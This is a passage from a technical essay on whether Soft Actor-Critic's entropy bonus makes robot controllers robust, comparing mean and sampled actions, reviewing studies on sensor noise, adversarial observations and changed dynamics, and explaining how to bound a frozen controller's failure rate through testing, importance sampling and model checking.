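A trained policy may be much more precise than this where precision matters. Most excursions are also harmless, because one action lasts a fiftieth of a second and a heavy leg responds mainly to the average of several actions. Over ten steps, the average deviation has a standard deviation of 0.028, so it almost never reaches 0.3. Sampling is dangerous where one action can do something the next can't undo, such as opening a gripper that is holding an object above a staircase.

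### An obstacle with two ways round

The mean action can also be the worse choice. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the critic's value for steering in direction $a$ is

$$Q(a)=-D\left(\frac{a^2}{b^2}-1\right)^2.$$

The directions $b$ and $-b$ go safely round and are worth 0. Straight ahead, at $a=0$, the value is $-D$. SAC fits a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ by maximising the average of $Q$ plus $\alpha\log\sigma$. Leaving out the squashing, the average of $Q$ is

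$$-D\left(\frac{\mu^4+6\mu^2\sigma^2+3\sigma^4}{b^4}-\frac{2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)}{b^2}+1\right).$$

Setting the objective's derivative with respect to μ to zero gives $\mu=0$ or $\mu^2=b^2-3\sigma^2$. The first solution points the mean straight at the obstacle. The second points it to one side, but closer to the middle as the policy widens. Comparing the objective at the two solutions shows that pointing to one side is better only when α is below about $0.49D$.

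| α as a share of $D$ | Mean of the best Gaussian | Standard deviation | Sampled actions within $b/2$ of the obstacle's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.98b$ | $0.11b$ | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | $0.96b$ | $0.16b$ | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | $0.90b$ | $0.25b$ | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.66b$ | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | $0.71b$ | 52% |

In the first three rows, the mean action takes the robot around the obstacle, and sampling adds a small risk of collision. In the last two, the mean action steers the robot into the obstacle every time, while almost half of the sampled actions point clear of it. But independent samples at successive steps tend to cancel out, so a robot that samples its actions gets past only if an early deviation takes it to a position where the mean action points to one side of the obstacle.

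At a temperature of 0.2, the change happens when $D$ is about 0.41. The penalty for a collision would normally be far larger than that, but the critic's estimates may still make $D$ small. If the obstacle is far away, going straight ahead loses little value because the robot can turn later. The critic may also have smoothed out the drop in value at the obstacle. In this example, the wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle is also a local optimum at every temperature. SAC usually starts with a wide distribution, so the mean could stay on the obstacle for a while even though picking a side would score higher.

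When an obstacle appears only after training, the critic was not trained with it, so its values do not separate the routes on either side. If the direct route was best in training, the mean action will follow it, and the robot will hit any obstacle in the way. This was the situation in the puck-pushing test.

### The effect of squashing

The name "mean action" is slightly misleading. SAC's software calculates it as tanh(μ), the hyperbolic tangent of the Gaussian's mean μ. Because tanh is an increasing function, half of the sampled actions lie below this value and half above, so it is the median of the squashed distribution. The average action is closer to zero, and the most probable action (the mode) is closer to the limit.

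The mode satisfies $a=\tanh(u)$ with

$$u=\mu+2\sigma^2\tanh(u).$$

For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, tanh(μ) is 0.76, the average action is 0.69 and the mode is 0.90. At the default entropy and near the middle of the action range, the three are nearly equal. They differ more near the limits, where σ is larger.

In *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that using tanh(μ) as the action biases the controller and that the small errors in each dimension add up. They replaced it with the mode of the action distribution, which they found by evaluating the density at 5,000 points per dimension. They tested both on four simulated humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions, including lifting a weight, turning cubes in the hand and moving items between shelves. With five seeds, using the mode earned more reward than using tanh(μ) on every task.

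Chen and colleagues' result shows that the usual deterministic action may not be the best one available. They compared only the two deterministic choices, so their result doesn't show whether sampling would have been better or worse. There is a theoretical case for the mode, since the distribution that SAC tries to match peaks at the action with the highest soft Q-value. But the squashed Gaussian only approximates that distribution. If μ is 0 and σ exceeds 0.71, the squashed Gaussian has two peaks, one towards each end of the range. At σ = 1 they lie at −0.96 and 0.96. A controller that acted on the mode would then jump from one extreme to the other whenever μ changed sign.

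*Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that SAC's performance fell drastically when a penalty on large actions replaced the hyperbolic tangent squashing. The paper suggests that the entropy objective caused the drop by encouraging the policy to keep widening its action distribution.

### Jerky motion and wear

Sampling also strains the hardware. Two consecutive independent samples with a standard deviation of 0.089 differ by 0.10 on average, even if the mean doesn't change. If the range from −1 to 1 represents a leg swing of 30 degrees to either side, the commanded angle changes by an average of 3 degrees every fiftieth of a second, or 150 degrees a second. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) warn in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such noise may damage gearboxes and actuators.

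They list several remedies from their own work on robots: penalising jerk in the reward, imitating smooth reference movements, adding learned corrections to a trajectory generator, using noise that changes slowly, and filtering the actions. They found that all of these work well, although some need manual tuning or extra data.

Filtering sampled actions smooths the motor commands but delays them. Suppose each command is 80 per cent of the previous command plus 20 per cent of the new action. The noise then changes the command from step to step by only about 15 per cent as much as it would without the filter. But the command lags behind the policy by four steps on average, or 80 milliseconds at 50 steps a second, which could be too slow to catch a stumble. Ibarz and colleagues found that SAC learned efficiently on a simulated four-legged robot without delays but failed when they increased the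 delay. Including recent observations and actions in the state helped.

State-dependent exploration, which Antonin Raffin and colleagues developed for robots, makes the noise smooth. The algorithm draws a random function of the state and keeps it for several steps instead of drawing fresh noise at each step, so the noise changes little if the state changes little. But deviations no longer cancel out. If the noise stayed constant for ten steps in the earlier example, an excursion beyond 0.3 would begin only about once every four and a half minutes, but it would last a fifth of a second and could move the leg.

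Switching to the mean action removes the sampling noise, but it doesn't guarantee smooth motion. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the learned gait may itself be jerky or waste energy. A policy can also react strongly to tiny changes in its observations, so sensor noise reaches the motors even without sampling. CAPS, a method by Siddharth Mysore and colleagues, addresses this with two penalties during training, one for different actions at consecutive steps and one for different actions in similar states. Unlike a filter, the penalties add no fixed delay, but too much weight on them would prevent the sharp responses a robot sometimes needs.

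### Testing both forms of the same policy

Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of sampling by running each trained policy with both sampled and mean actions, from the same starting states and under the same disturbances. Both tests would use the same weights, so differences between training seeds could not explain the result. This requires no extra training, only more rollouts, including repeated ones for the sampled actions.

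The comparison also needs policies trained with the same code at a temperature close to zero. If the benefit of entropy comes from safety margins and practice at recovering, high-temperature policies should withstand pushes and heavier loads better than low-temperature policies when both use mean actions. If the benefit comes from variety, it should appear mainly with sampled actions, and mainly in tests such as a blocked route. Both explanations could be true for different disturbances.

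A further run with constant noise added to the low-temperature policies would test whether it matters that SAC adjusts its noise to the state. Eysenbach and Levine did much of this in their navigation task, but they did not include the maximum-entropy policy with its own noise switched off.

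## Which disturbances the robustness covers

A controller can handle pushes well and sensor noise badly, or the reverse. Suppose a controller has to keep a cart at position zero. At each step it reads the position $x_t$ with a sensor error $e_t$ and moves the cart back by a fraction $g$ of the reading, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t-g\,(x_t+e_t)$. The table compares three values of $g$.

| Fraction $g$ | Share of a push left after 5 steps | Spread of positions from random sensor noise of size 1 | Offset from a constant sensor error of 1 | Motor strength at which control fails |
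|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.33 | 1 | 10 times normal |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.58 | 1 | 4 times normal |
| 0.9 | 0.001% | 0.90 | 1 | 2.2 times normal |

Calling any of the three controllers "robust" means little unless the disturbance is specified. The gentle controller averages out most of the sensor noise and tolerates a motor much stronger than expected, but it recovers slowly from a push. The brisk one recovers almost immediately but passes most of the sensor noise on to the cart. None of the three can compensate for a sensor that always errs in the same direction.

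*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, classifies disturbances by where they enter: what the controller observes, the action it sends, or the environment itself. They can arise as random noise, an adversary's choice, a shift in the robot's own dynamics, or an outside event such as wind or a person's intervention. Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often fell short on difficult tasks even when disturbances had only one point of entry.

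### Pushes, motor errors and changed dynamics

In the cart example, temperature has no effect on the best value of $g$. If the reward falls with the square of the position and the square of the action, and actions have no limits, the soft Q-value is a parabola in the action with the same curvature $k$ in every state. The best standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{\alpha/k}$ everywhere. The noise lowers the expected return by the same amount in every state, and the entropy bonus is also the same, so the entropy term adds a constant to every state's value and doesn't move the peak of the parabola. A controller that takes the mean action behaves identically whether it was trained at a temperature of 0.01 or 10.

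Any robustness that entropy gives to the mean action must therefore come from something this problem lacks, such as an edge, a limit on the motors, a choice of routes, or imperfect learning. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies edges and defines a controller as robust if it still avoids failure when its actions are noisier than in training. Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee concerns the return instead.

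Their explanation starts with the number of safe actions in a state. A policy that must never fail can choose only among those actions, so its entropy is at most the logarithm of their number. On a grid with four directions of movement, the limit is log 4, or 1.386, in open ground and log 3, or 1.099, next to a cliff. Each step beside the cliff therefore earns about 0.288α less entropy bonus. In Massiani and colleagues' grid, the cliff is three cells long and every step reduces the reward by 1. Walking one row further away takes one extra step, so by a rough count that ignores discounting, the detour gives a higher total of reward and bonus once α exceeds about 1.16.

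This argument assumes that the policy is forbidden to fall. Standard SAC has no such constraint, and in this grid a fall without a penalty would be as good as success, because the cliff and the target both keep the walker permanently, leave all actions available, and stop the loss of reward. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the most probable action safe in every state from which failure is avoidable, although a policy that samples its actions always has a small chance of choosing a fatal one. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because the entropy bonus would eventually outweigh any fixed penalty. When the penalty is too small, entropy can push the policy over the edge instead of away from it, which is the entropy trap described by Zhang, Chang and Gao.

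Massiani and colleagues tested this by training SAC at different temperatures on a pendulum and the one-legged Hopper. They trained without added noise, then ran 100 episodes at each temperature with uniform random noise added to the policy's most probable action. The pendulum starts upright. Its reward increases as it leans towards 40 degrees, and leaning beyond 90 degrees is a failure, with a penalty of 90. At higher temperatures, the pendulum settled closer to upright and withstood much stronger noise. Hopper, with a failure penalty of 500, also withstood more noise at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly, and under some high-temperature policies it stood still.

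This is good evidence because the comparison varies the temperature within one algorithm, and because the controllers did not sample their actions, so the benefit cannot come from randomness during the test. However, the benefit came with lower return, and a robot that stands still may be safe but fails at its task. Massiani and colleagues advise against reducing the temperature to zero during training if robustness matters, which is the opposite of the usual remedy for an entropy trap. Their advice makes sense if the failure penalty is large enough, but otherwise keeping the temperature high could do harm.

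Noise on the actions resembles a faulty motor or a stream of small knocks. Tolerating it is weaker evidence that a policy can handle a single hard shove, and weaker still for a lasting change such as a heavier load. The main evidence on lasting changes is still mixed. Eysenbach and Levine's simulated robots coped with altered masses and a displaced hole when trained at large temperatures, but plain SAC did poorly with weakened engines in the DR-SAC tests.

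### Random sensor noise

Little of the theory applies to sensor noise. Eysenbach and Levine's theorems let an adversary change the reward or the dynamics, but they assume the policy still sees the true state. SAC randomizes the action after the policy has read the state, so in training the policy learns to recover from bad actions using accurate readings, but not to handle inaccurate ones. If entropy helps with sensor noise, it probably does so indirectly, for instance by producing a smoother policy whose actions change less when the reading changes.

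Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such an effect in two chaotic systems, where small differences in state grow quickly. These were the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable patterns such as those in a flame front. They used PPO rather than SAC because comparisons between algorithms are uncertain, and trained ten policies at each of five starting entropy coefficients. Training used exact observations and lasted one million steps for Lorenz and two million for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. Each coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies trained on the same objective after that.

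For the test, they added Gaussian noise of three different strengths to the observations and measured the relative rise in cost,

$$\frac{J_{\text{noisy}}-J_{\text{clean}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

On the Lorenz system, the rise tended to shrink as the entropy coefficient increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it shrank as the coefficient increased to an intermediate value, then grew again, most clearly at the highest value.

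Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also computed two measures of the trained networks' complexity. The simpler one is the product of the norms of the policy network's layers, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch its input. Two layers with norms of 3 and 2, for example, can change the output at most six times as fast as the input. This product tracked the robustness results, including the reversal on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. The other measure is the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply action probabilities respond to small changes in the network's weights. Policies that were less robust to noise tended to have more extreme values of this trace.

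The layer norms are more convincing than the Fisher measure. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ, the Fisher measure equals the squared sensitivity of the mean divided by σ², so doubling σ cuts it to a quarter even if the mean action stays the same in every state.

A similar problem affects the relative rise in cost. Suppose cost is proportional to the variance of the action, and sensor noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. A narrow policy with σ = 0.05 goes from a variance of 0.0025 to 0.0125, a rise of 400 per cent. A wide policy with σ = 0.2 goes from 0.04 to 0.05, a rise of 25 per cent. The noise adds 0.01 to both variances, and the wide policy's cost is still four times as high. How far this explains the result depends on how wide the policies were at the end of training, three quarters of which took place without any bonus.

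### The ARCUS-H evaluation

The opposite result comes from *ARCUS-H* (2026), Karim Zinebi's tool for testing trained policies under stress. The first version of the paper, a preprint posted on Zenodo in March 2026 without peer review, covered seven algorithms, including SAC and TD3, in nine environments. Zinebi's later release covers 51 algorithm-environment pairs, eight kinds of stress, ten seeds and 979,200 episodes. According to a forum post announcing the *ARCUS-H* results, SAC "collapses" in 92.5 per cent of cases under observation noise, and TD3 in 61.0 per cent. The post concludes that entropy maximisation makes SAC more sensitive to noisy sensors.

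*ARCUS-H* runs each policy for 40 normal episodes, 40 under stress and 40 afterwards. It combines five quantities into one score: competence, policy consistency, temporal stability, observation reliability, and how far the entropy of the actions has shifted. The normal episodes set a threshold for that policy, and a collapse means a score beyond that threshold rather than a fall or a crash. The threshold is intended to give a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal cases, and the average rate in the later release is about 6.1 per cent.

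Each policy's threshold is calculated from its own normal scores, so a consistent policy faces a stricter test. Suppose one policy averages 0.90 in normal episodes with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve, their thresholds are about 0.88 and 0.64. If noise then lowers both policies' scores by 0.05, the consistent policy collapses in nearly every episode and the erratic one in about 13 per cent, even though the consistent policy still has the higher average.

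One of the original stress tests reverses the sign of the reward. As a forum user pointed out, a trained policy does not take the reward as an input, so its actions stay the same and only the recorded reward changes. Zinebi accepted the point and promised to report this test separately. Observation noise does change a policy's actions, so the objection does not apply directly to the SAC figure, but an operator still cannot infer from a high collapse rate how often the robot would fall. The results post gives the share of stability explained by reward as 3.7 per cent in its heading and 5.7 per cent in the text. The reported correlation of 0.24 supports the second figure.

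Even with a perfect measure, SAC against TD3 would be a poor test of entropy, because much else differs:

- **Exploration.** As *RIS-Enabled Wireless Channel Equalization* (2026) notes, TD3 explores only through noise added to the chosen action.
- **Critic targets.** *Enhancing sample efficiency in reinforcement-learning-based flow control* (2026) prints the two update rules. TD3 takes the next action from a slowly updated copy of the actor and adds limited noise to it, whereas SAC samples from its current policy.
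- **Timing.** TD3 updates its actor less often than its critics, which is the "delayed" in its full name, twin delayed DDPG.

The forum post attributes some of the difference to TD3's noisy targets, an explanation that does not involve SAC's entropy. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 by default, more than twice the 0.089 implied by SAC's default target entropy. If the explanation is right, TD3 coped better with noise partly because it smoothed its critic more, which would support the case for randomness in training.

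Other comparisons have the same limitation. The Vector Institute's *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* compares SAC with PPO and with controllers trained against an adversary, all on a cart that balances a pole. Such a benchmark can still help an engineer choose between finished algorithms.

### Why the two findings may both be right

| | Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues | *ARCUS-H* |
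|---|---|---|
| Comparison | PPO at five entropy coefficients | SAC against TD3 |
| Entropy bonus late in training | None | Active in SAC, absent in TD3 |
| Tasks | Two chaotic systems | Twelve environments, including simulated robots |
| Measure | Relative rise in cost | Departure from the policy's own normal score |
| Result under sensor noise | More entropy helps, with a reversal on one system | SAC collapses more often |

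The timing of the bonus may matter most. In the PPO experiments, entropy could only influence where the policy ended up after its early training, much as in the work on smoother optimisation by Ahmed and colleagues. SAC rewards entropy until training ends. Early randomness could lead to a smoother policy, while a lasting bonus could affect the final policy differently. The strength of the bonus matters too, since the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky results show effects in opposite directions within one experiment.

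The outcome could also depend on whether the controllers sampled their actions. The cost used for PPO is defined as an average over the policy's random actions, which favours wide policies, as in the variance example. *ARCUS-H* has a setting for whether actions are sampled or deterministic. Its total of 979,200 episodes is twice 51 × 10 × 8 × 120, so each policy may have run in both modes. If so, the headline rate for SAC would combine results from two controllers.

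The effect of a wrong sensor reading depends on the task. A system held near an equilibrium performs slightly worse with each error. A running robot with a wrong tilt reading may fall, and a faster gait leaves less room for error. In the first *ARCUS-H* release, policies for simulated robots collapsed in 66 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with 33 to 69 per cent in simpler control tasks. Zinebi found that the agents with the highest rewards, SAC and TD3 on simulated robots, collapsed most. If SAC's gaits were also faster than TD3's, speed alone could produce part of the difference between them.

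The PPO study deserves more weight on the effect of entropy because it changed only the entropy coefficient, but it covers just two systems and a different algorithm. The *ARCUS-H* figures are a reason to test a SAC controller with noisy sensors before using it, but they are weak evidence that the temperature causes the sensitivity to noise.

### Sensor errors chosen by an adversary

Random errors partly cancel over time, but an adversary can make them all point the same way, like the constant sensor error in the cart example. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gave this problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The world is in state $s$, and the adversary shows the policy a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$ around it. The policy acts on the false state, and the world responds from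 the true one. The aim is

$$\max_\pi\min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)).$$

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that perturbs the agent's state observations. The paper distinguishes robustness to these perturbations from robustness to changed dynamics, which often goes by the same name.

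Entropy gives at most partial protection against false states. If a false state shifts a Gaussian policy's mean by $m$ and leaves σ unchanged, the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. For a shift of 0.1, the divergence is 2.0 at σ = 0.05 and only 0.125 at σ = 0.2, so the wider policy changes much less by this measure. Its mean still moves just as far, however, and over many steps the randomness in the actions averages out while the shift remains. If the controller takes the mean action, a larger σ gives no protection.

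The 2020 paper adds a training penalty on how much the policy's output can change when the observation moves within the permitted set. It reports hardened versions of PPO, DDPG and DQN (an algorithm for discrete actions), with each experiment repeated at least 15 times to check that training converged. It does not include a hardened version of SAC, so it does not show whether a higher temperature helps against such attacks. This could be tested with Gu and colleagues' benchmark, which supports adversarial disturbances of observations. In one version, a large language model is given the task, the current state and the reward, and generates the false state.

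### New situations

A blocked route or denser traffic changes which states a controller encounters, even if the sensors and motors work normally. The variety that maximum-entropy training encourages may help here. But the width of the policy's distribution reflects how many actions the critic rates as nearly equal, and in a new state those ratings are guesses, so the width doesn't show whether a state is unfamiliar. Li argues in *RSCA* that methods such as SAC and PPO underestimate their uncertainty in changed conditions, and proposes measuring it by the disagreement among several networks.

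A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology varied SAC's temperature directly. Polovina (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain*, trained simulated cars on a four-lane motorway with 20 other vehicles, for 100,000 steps and with five seeds per setting. The tests used 10, 30, 70 or 130 vehicles, first on the same road and then on a two-lane road with aggressive drivers. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the results were:

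| Temperature | Crash rate, four lanes | Crash rate, two lanes | Average reward, two lanes | Loss of reward from four to two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18% | 68% | 90 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 11% | 118 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 13% | 120 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 2% | 138 | 2% |
| Automatic | 1% | 2% | 146 | 2% |

The pattern favours high temperatures, but it partly reflects how well the cars learned to drive rather than their robustness. The car trained at 0.001 crashed in 12 per cent of tests with 10 vehicles on the original road, even though these conditions were easier than those in training, so it had not learned to drive well. The thesis describes its crash rate on that road as "zero or near-zero", which its own table contradicts. The comparison between 0.2 and 0.9 is more informative about robustness, because the car trained at 0.2 earned more reward during training but the car trained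 at 0.9 did better in every test.

The method of testing may explain some of this reversal. At every step, Polovina averaged the actions of five policies trained with different seeds instead of testing each policy separately. Averaging removes much of the randomness that would have held back the policy trained at 0.9, and it hides any single bad seed. The result therefore applies to five policies running together, which few cars would use. As student work in one simulator, the study is only suggestive, but it is one of the few that vary the temperature and measure crashes.

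### An experiment that would settle the conflict

| Disturbance | Best evidence | Effect of more entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dynamics | Eysenbach and Levine's tests with altered masses and a displaced hole | Helps at large temperatures in simulation; no general guarantee |
| Pushes and motor errors | Massiani and colleagues, for noise added to the actions | Helps if failure carries a large penalty, at a cost in speed or return |
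| Random sensor noise | Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues, for PPO | Helps up to a point; may reverse at high settings |
| Adversarial sensor errors | Hardened versions of PPO, DDPG and DQN, with no comparison of temperatures | Unknown |
| New situations | Eysenbach and Levine's blocked route; Polovina's driving tests | Probably helps; not yet shown for single controllers that take the mean action |

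To resolve the conflict over sensor noise, researchers could train SAC with one code base and vary only α, keeping the reward, the failure penalty and the rule for ending an episode fixed. They could compare several fixed values of α from near zero upwards, the automatic setting, and a schedule that falls to zero after a quarter of training, as in the PPO study. They would then test every policy under all five kinds of disturbance at several strengths, with both sampled and mean actions. Reporting failures and absolute returns alongside relative losses would prevent a wide or weak policy from looking robust only because its return was already low without disturbance. Comparing policies with similar undisturbed returns would help separate robustness from better learning.

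The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Detecting a rise from 20 to 50 per cent in the share of controllers that fail too often under a given disturbance takes about 36 seeds per temperature, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200. If sensitivity to sensor noise grew with α in such a test, the explanation in *ARCUS-H* for the gap between SAC and TD3 would be right. If sensitivity stayed flat or fell, the gap would have to come from the other differences between the two algorithms or from the way the tool scores a collapse.

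## How to test such a controller for safety-critical use

An assessor deciding whether a machine may operate near people needs an upper limit on how often its particular controller fails under stated conditions. SAC training produces network weights, a critic and a record of average returns, but not this limit. The SAC objective doesn't define failure either, so the assessor must define it, for example as "the robot touches a person" or "the body hits the floor".

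### One frozen controller

The test is of a single controller with fixed weights that either samples its actions or takes the mean action. The controller also includes its action limits, its filters and the number of actions it takes per second. The test conditions include the floor, the load, the sensors and the people nearby.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the agent learns in simulation, and engineers then apply its policy to live traffic data without further training. If engineers retrain a policy, the old test results no longer apply, even if they change only the random seed.

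A controller chosen as the best of several seeds also needs fresh tests. Suppose ten controllers each fail in 1 per cent of rollouts, and an engineer runs each one 300 times. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does not fail in any of its runs. The engineer would pick that one, although it is no safer than the others.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, it gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

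$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\log 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time on one robot at a minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |

If the controller fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7; with two failures it becomes 6.3, and with three it becomes 7.8. The assessor should fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who continues until the record looks good enough will pass too many bad controllers. A simulator that runs 4,000 robots in parallel at normal speed completes 3 million one-minute runs in 12.5 hours, but the limit then applies only to the simulated robot.

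The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the controller always fails in one scenario in 100, where a scenario is a starting state plus the outside conditions. A tester who picks 30 scenarios at random and runs each 100 times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs, although the true failure rate is 1 per cent. With 3,000 different scenarios, the tester would almost certainly see a failure. If the controller takes its mean action in a noise-free simulator, repeating a scenario adds no information.

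A controller that samples its actions may pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. If it falls beside a particular staircase in 30 per cent of attempts, there is a 70 per cent chance of seeing no fall in a single run and about a 3 per cent chance of seeing none in ten. The 3/n formula applies to each scenario separately, so 300 repeats without a fall support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate at that staircase. An assessor who only wants the overall failure rate should use each run to test a new scenario. Repeats are necessary when the controller must handle every item on a list of known hazards. On real hardware, sensor noise and small differences in the floor make repeats useful for mean-action controllers too.

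Failures need to be counted separately from average return, because a controller that occasionally crashes can still have the higher average. Suppose one controller has a return of 1,000 in every rollout, while another has a return of 1,010 in 999 rollouts out of 1,000 and crashes in the remaining one, for a return of −1,000. The second controller has the higher average, about 1,008, and a test of 100 rollouts would miss its crashes about 90% of the time.

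### Why the critic is a poor estimate of risk

SAC's critic gives a value to every state and action, but a low value can be a misleading warning of danger because the critic estimates the soft Q-value, which includes future entropy. For example, a robot with eight action dimensions, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99 might have a policy entropy of −4 in an open hall and −12 in a narrow corridor. If the robot stays where it is, the entropy difference alone makes the soft value 160 lower in the corridor, even though the robot may earn the same reward and fall equally often in both places. In an entropy trap, the opposite error occurs and the hopeless state gets the higher value.

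Even without the entropy term, the training objective would still be an average over rollouts. If a fall reduces the return by 100 units and happens once in 1,000 rollouts, it lowers the expected return by only 0.1. Discounting shrinks the effect further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of its full penalty. Errors in a neural network's estimates of the return can easily be larger than these effects.

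SAC trains its critics to evaluate a policy that samples its actions, so their values may not be accurate for a controller that takes the mean action. Agreement between the two critics is weak evidence that their values are correct, because both learn from the same data and targets and can have the same errors.

An engineer can instead train a separate network to predict the probability that the frozen controller will fail, with no entropy term or discounting in the training target. New rollouts can test the predictions. If they are accurate, about 100 of 10,000 independent cases with a predicted risk of 1 per cent should end in failure. The predictor is most useful for choosing what to test next, and even the soft critic may help with that. A poor choice of scenarios wastes tests, but it doesn't bias the estimated failure rate if the tester corrects for how the scenarios were chosen.

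### Searching for failures

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues used this idea in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). A good controller fails so rarely that its own record contains almost no failures to guide a search. They therefore used training data and related but less robust agents to learn which situations lead to failure. They then tested the final agent in the situations where they expected it to fail, while keeping the estimate of its failure probability unbiased. On a simulated humanoid and in simulated driving, this method found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, taking minutes to hours instead of days.

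SAC suits the approach because each training run produces many weaker controllers before the final one. But early SAC policies are usually more random than the final policy, so they may fail for different reasons. A fast gait that a robot learns late in training can also have faults that no earlier policy had.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, whereas earlier demonstrations had used simpler academic driving software. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that are both plausible and harmful. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce disturbances that lead to failure. Both found rare failures where random testing found none. The paper also used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions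 in which data vary, to extract a sensor-noise pattern shared by the failures. Engineers can use such a pattern to look for the cause.

These searches treat the controller and the simulator as a black box, so they work on systems as large as a humanoid or a truck. However, a search that finds no failures does not establish an upper bound on the failure rate, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

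### Importance sampling

To turn a targeted search into a failure rate, testers use importance sampling. They run dangerous scenarios more often than these occur in practice, then give each result a weight to correct for this. If scenario $s_i$ has probability $p(s_i)$ in practice and $q(s_i)$ in the test, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i\,\mathbf 1_f(s_i),\qquad W_i=\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)},$$

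where $\mathbf 1_f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the floor is wet in one rollout in 1,000, and the robot falls in 20 per cent of rollouts on a wet floor and never on a dry one. The true failure rate is 0.02 per cent, and 1,000 ordinary rollouts would probably contain no fall. If the tester wets the floor in half of 1,000 rollouts, about 100 end in a fall. Each of these has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is again 0.02 per cent.

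*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for the four-legged Go2 robot. At that rate, ordinary testing needs roughly 2,800 rollouts for each expected failure, and about 280,000 to collect the 100 failures that would estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. If a physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 rollouts would have less than a 2 per cent chance of producing any failures.

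Weights can also make an estimate unreliable. In the wet-floor test, one unexpected fall on the dry floor would have a weight of 2 and add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, ten times its previous value. If the tester had never used a dry floor, the estimate would have left out such falls. The Go2 test avoids this by mixing in some other scenarios, so that every scenario has some chance of selection.

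When the tester changes the disturbance at every step, a rollout's weight is the product of its step weights. If these vary independently by 10 per cent around 1, the products vary so much after 500 steps that, by a common rule of thumb, 1,000 rollouts are about as informative as seven unweighted ones. Importance sampling therefore works best when a few choices, such as the load and the floor, determine most of the risk.

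The 3/n limit does not hold for weighted runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of samples. The guarantee gives a limit on the error of the estimated failure rate and the confidence that this limit holds for the random sample drawn.

### Model checking

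Formal verification covers every case in a mathematical model of the system, including those that no test has tried. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a trained policy with a Markov decision process and a precise safety requirement. For example, the requirement could be that a robot's probability of falling within 500 steps is below 0.001. The Storm model checker then checks whether the resulting model meets the requirement. Gross and Spieker tested the method on several benchmarks and concluded that it suits stochastic policies.

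Suppose a robot takes ten steps along a ledge and has a 1 per cent chance of stepping off each time. Its overall chance of falling is 9.6 per cent. Analysing only the most probable action at each step would put that chance at zero.

Model checking needs a model with a finite number of states. If an engineer divides each variable into 20 levels, six variables give 64 million states, which a large computer can handle. Twelve variables give 4 × 10¹⁵, which is far too many to list. The engineer must also divide SAC's continuous actions into levels, and the result applies to the real machine only if the engineer can limit the error from this rounding. In practice, model checking suits small problems or heavily simplified versions of large ones.

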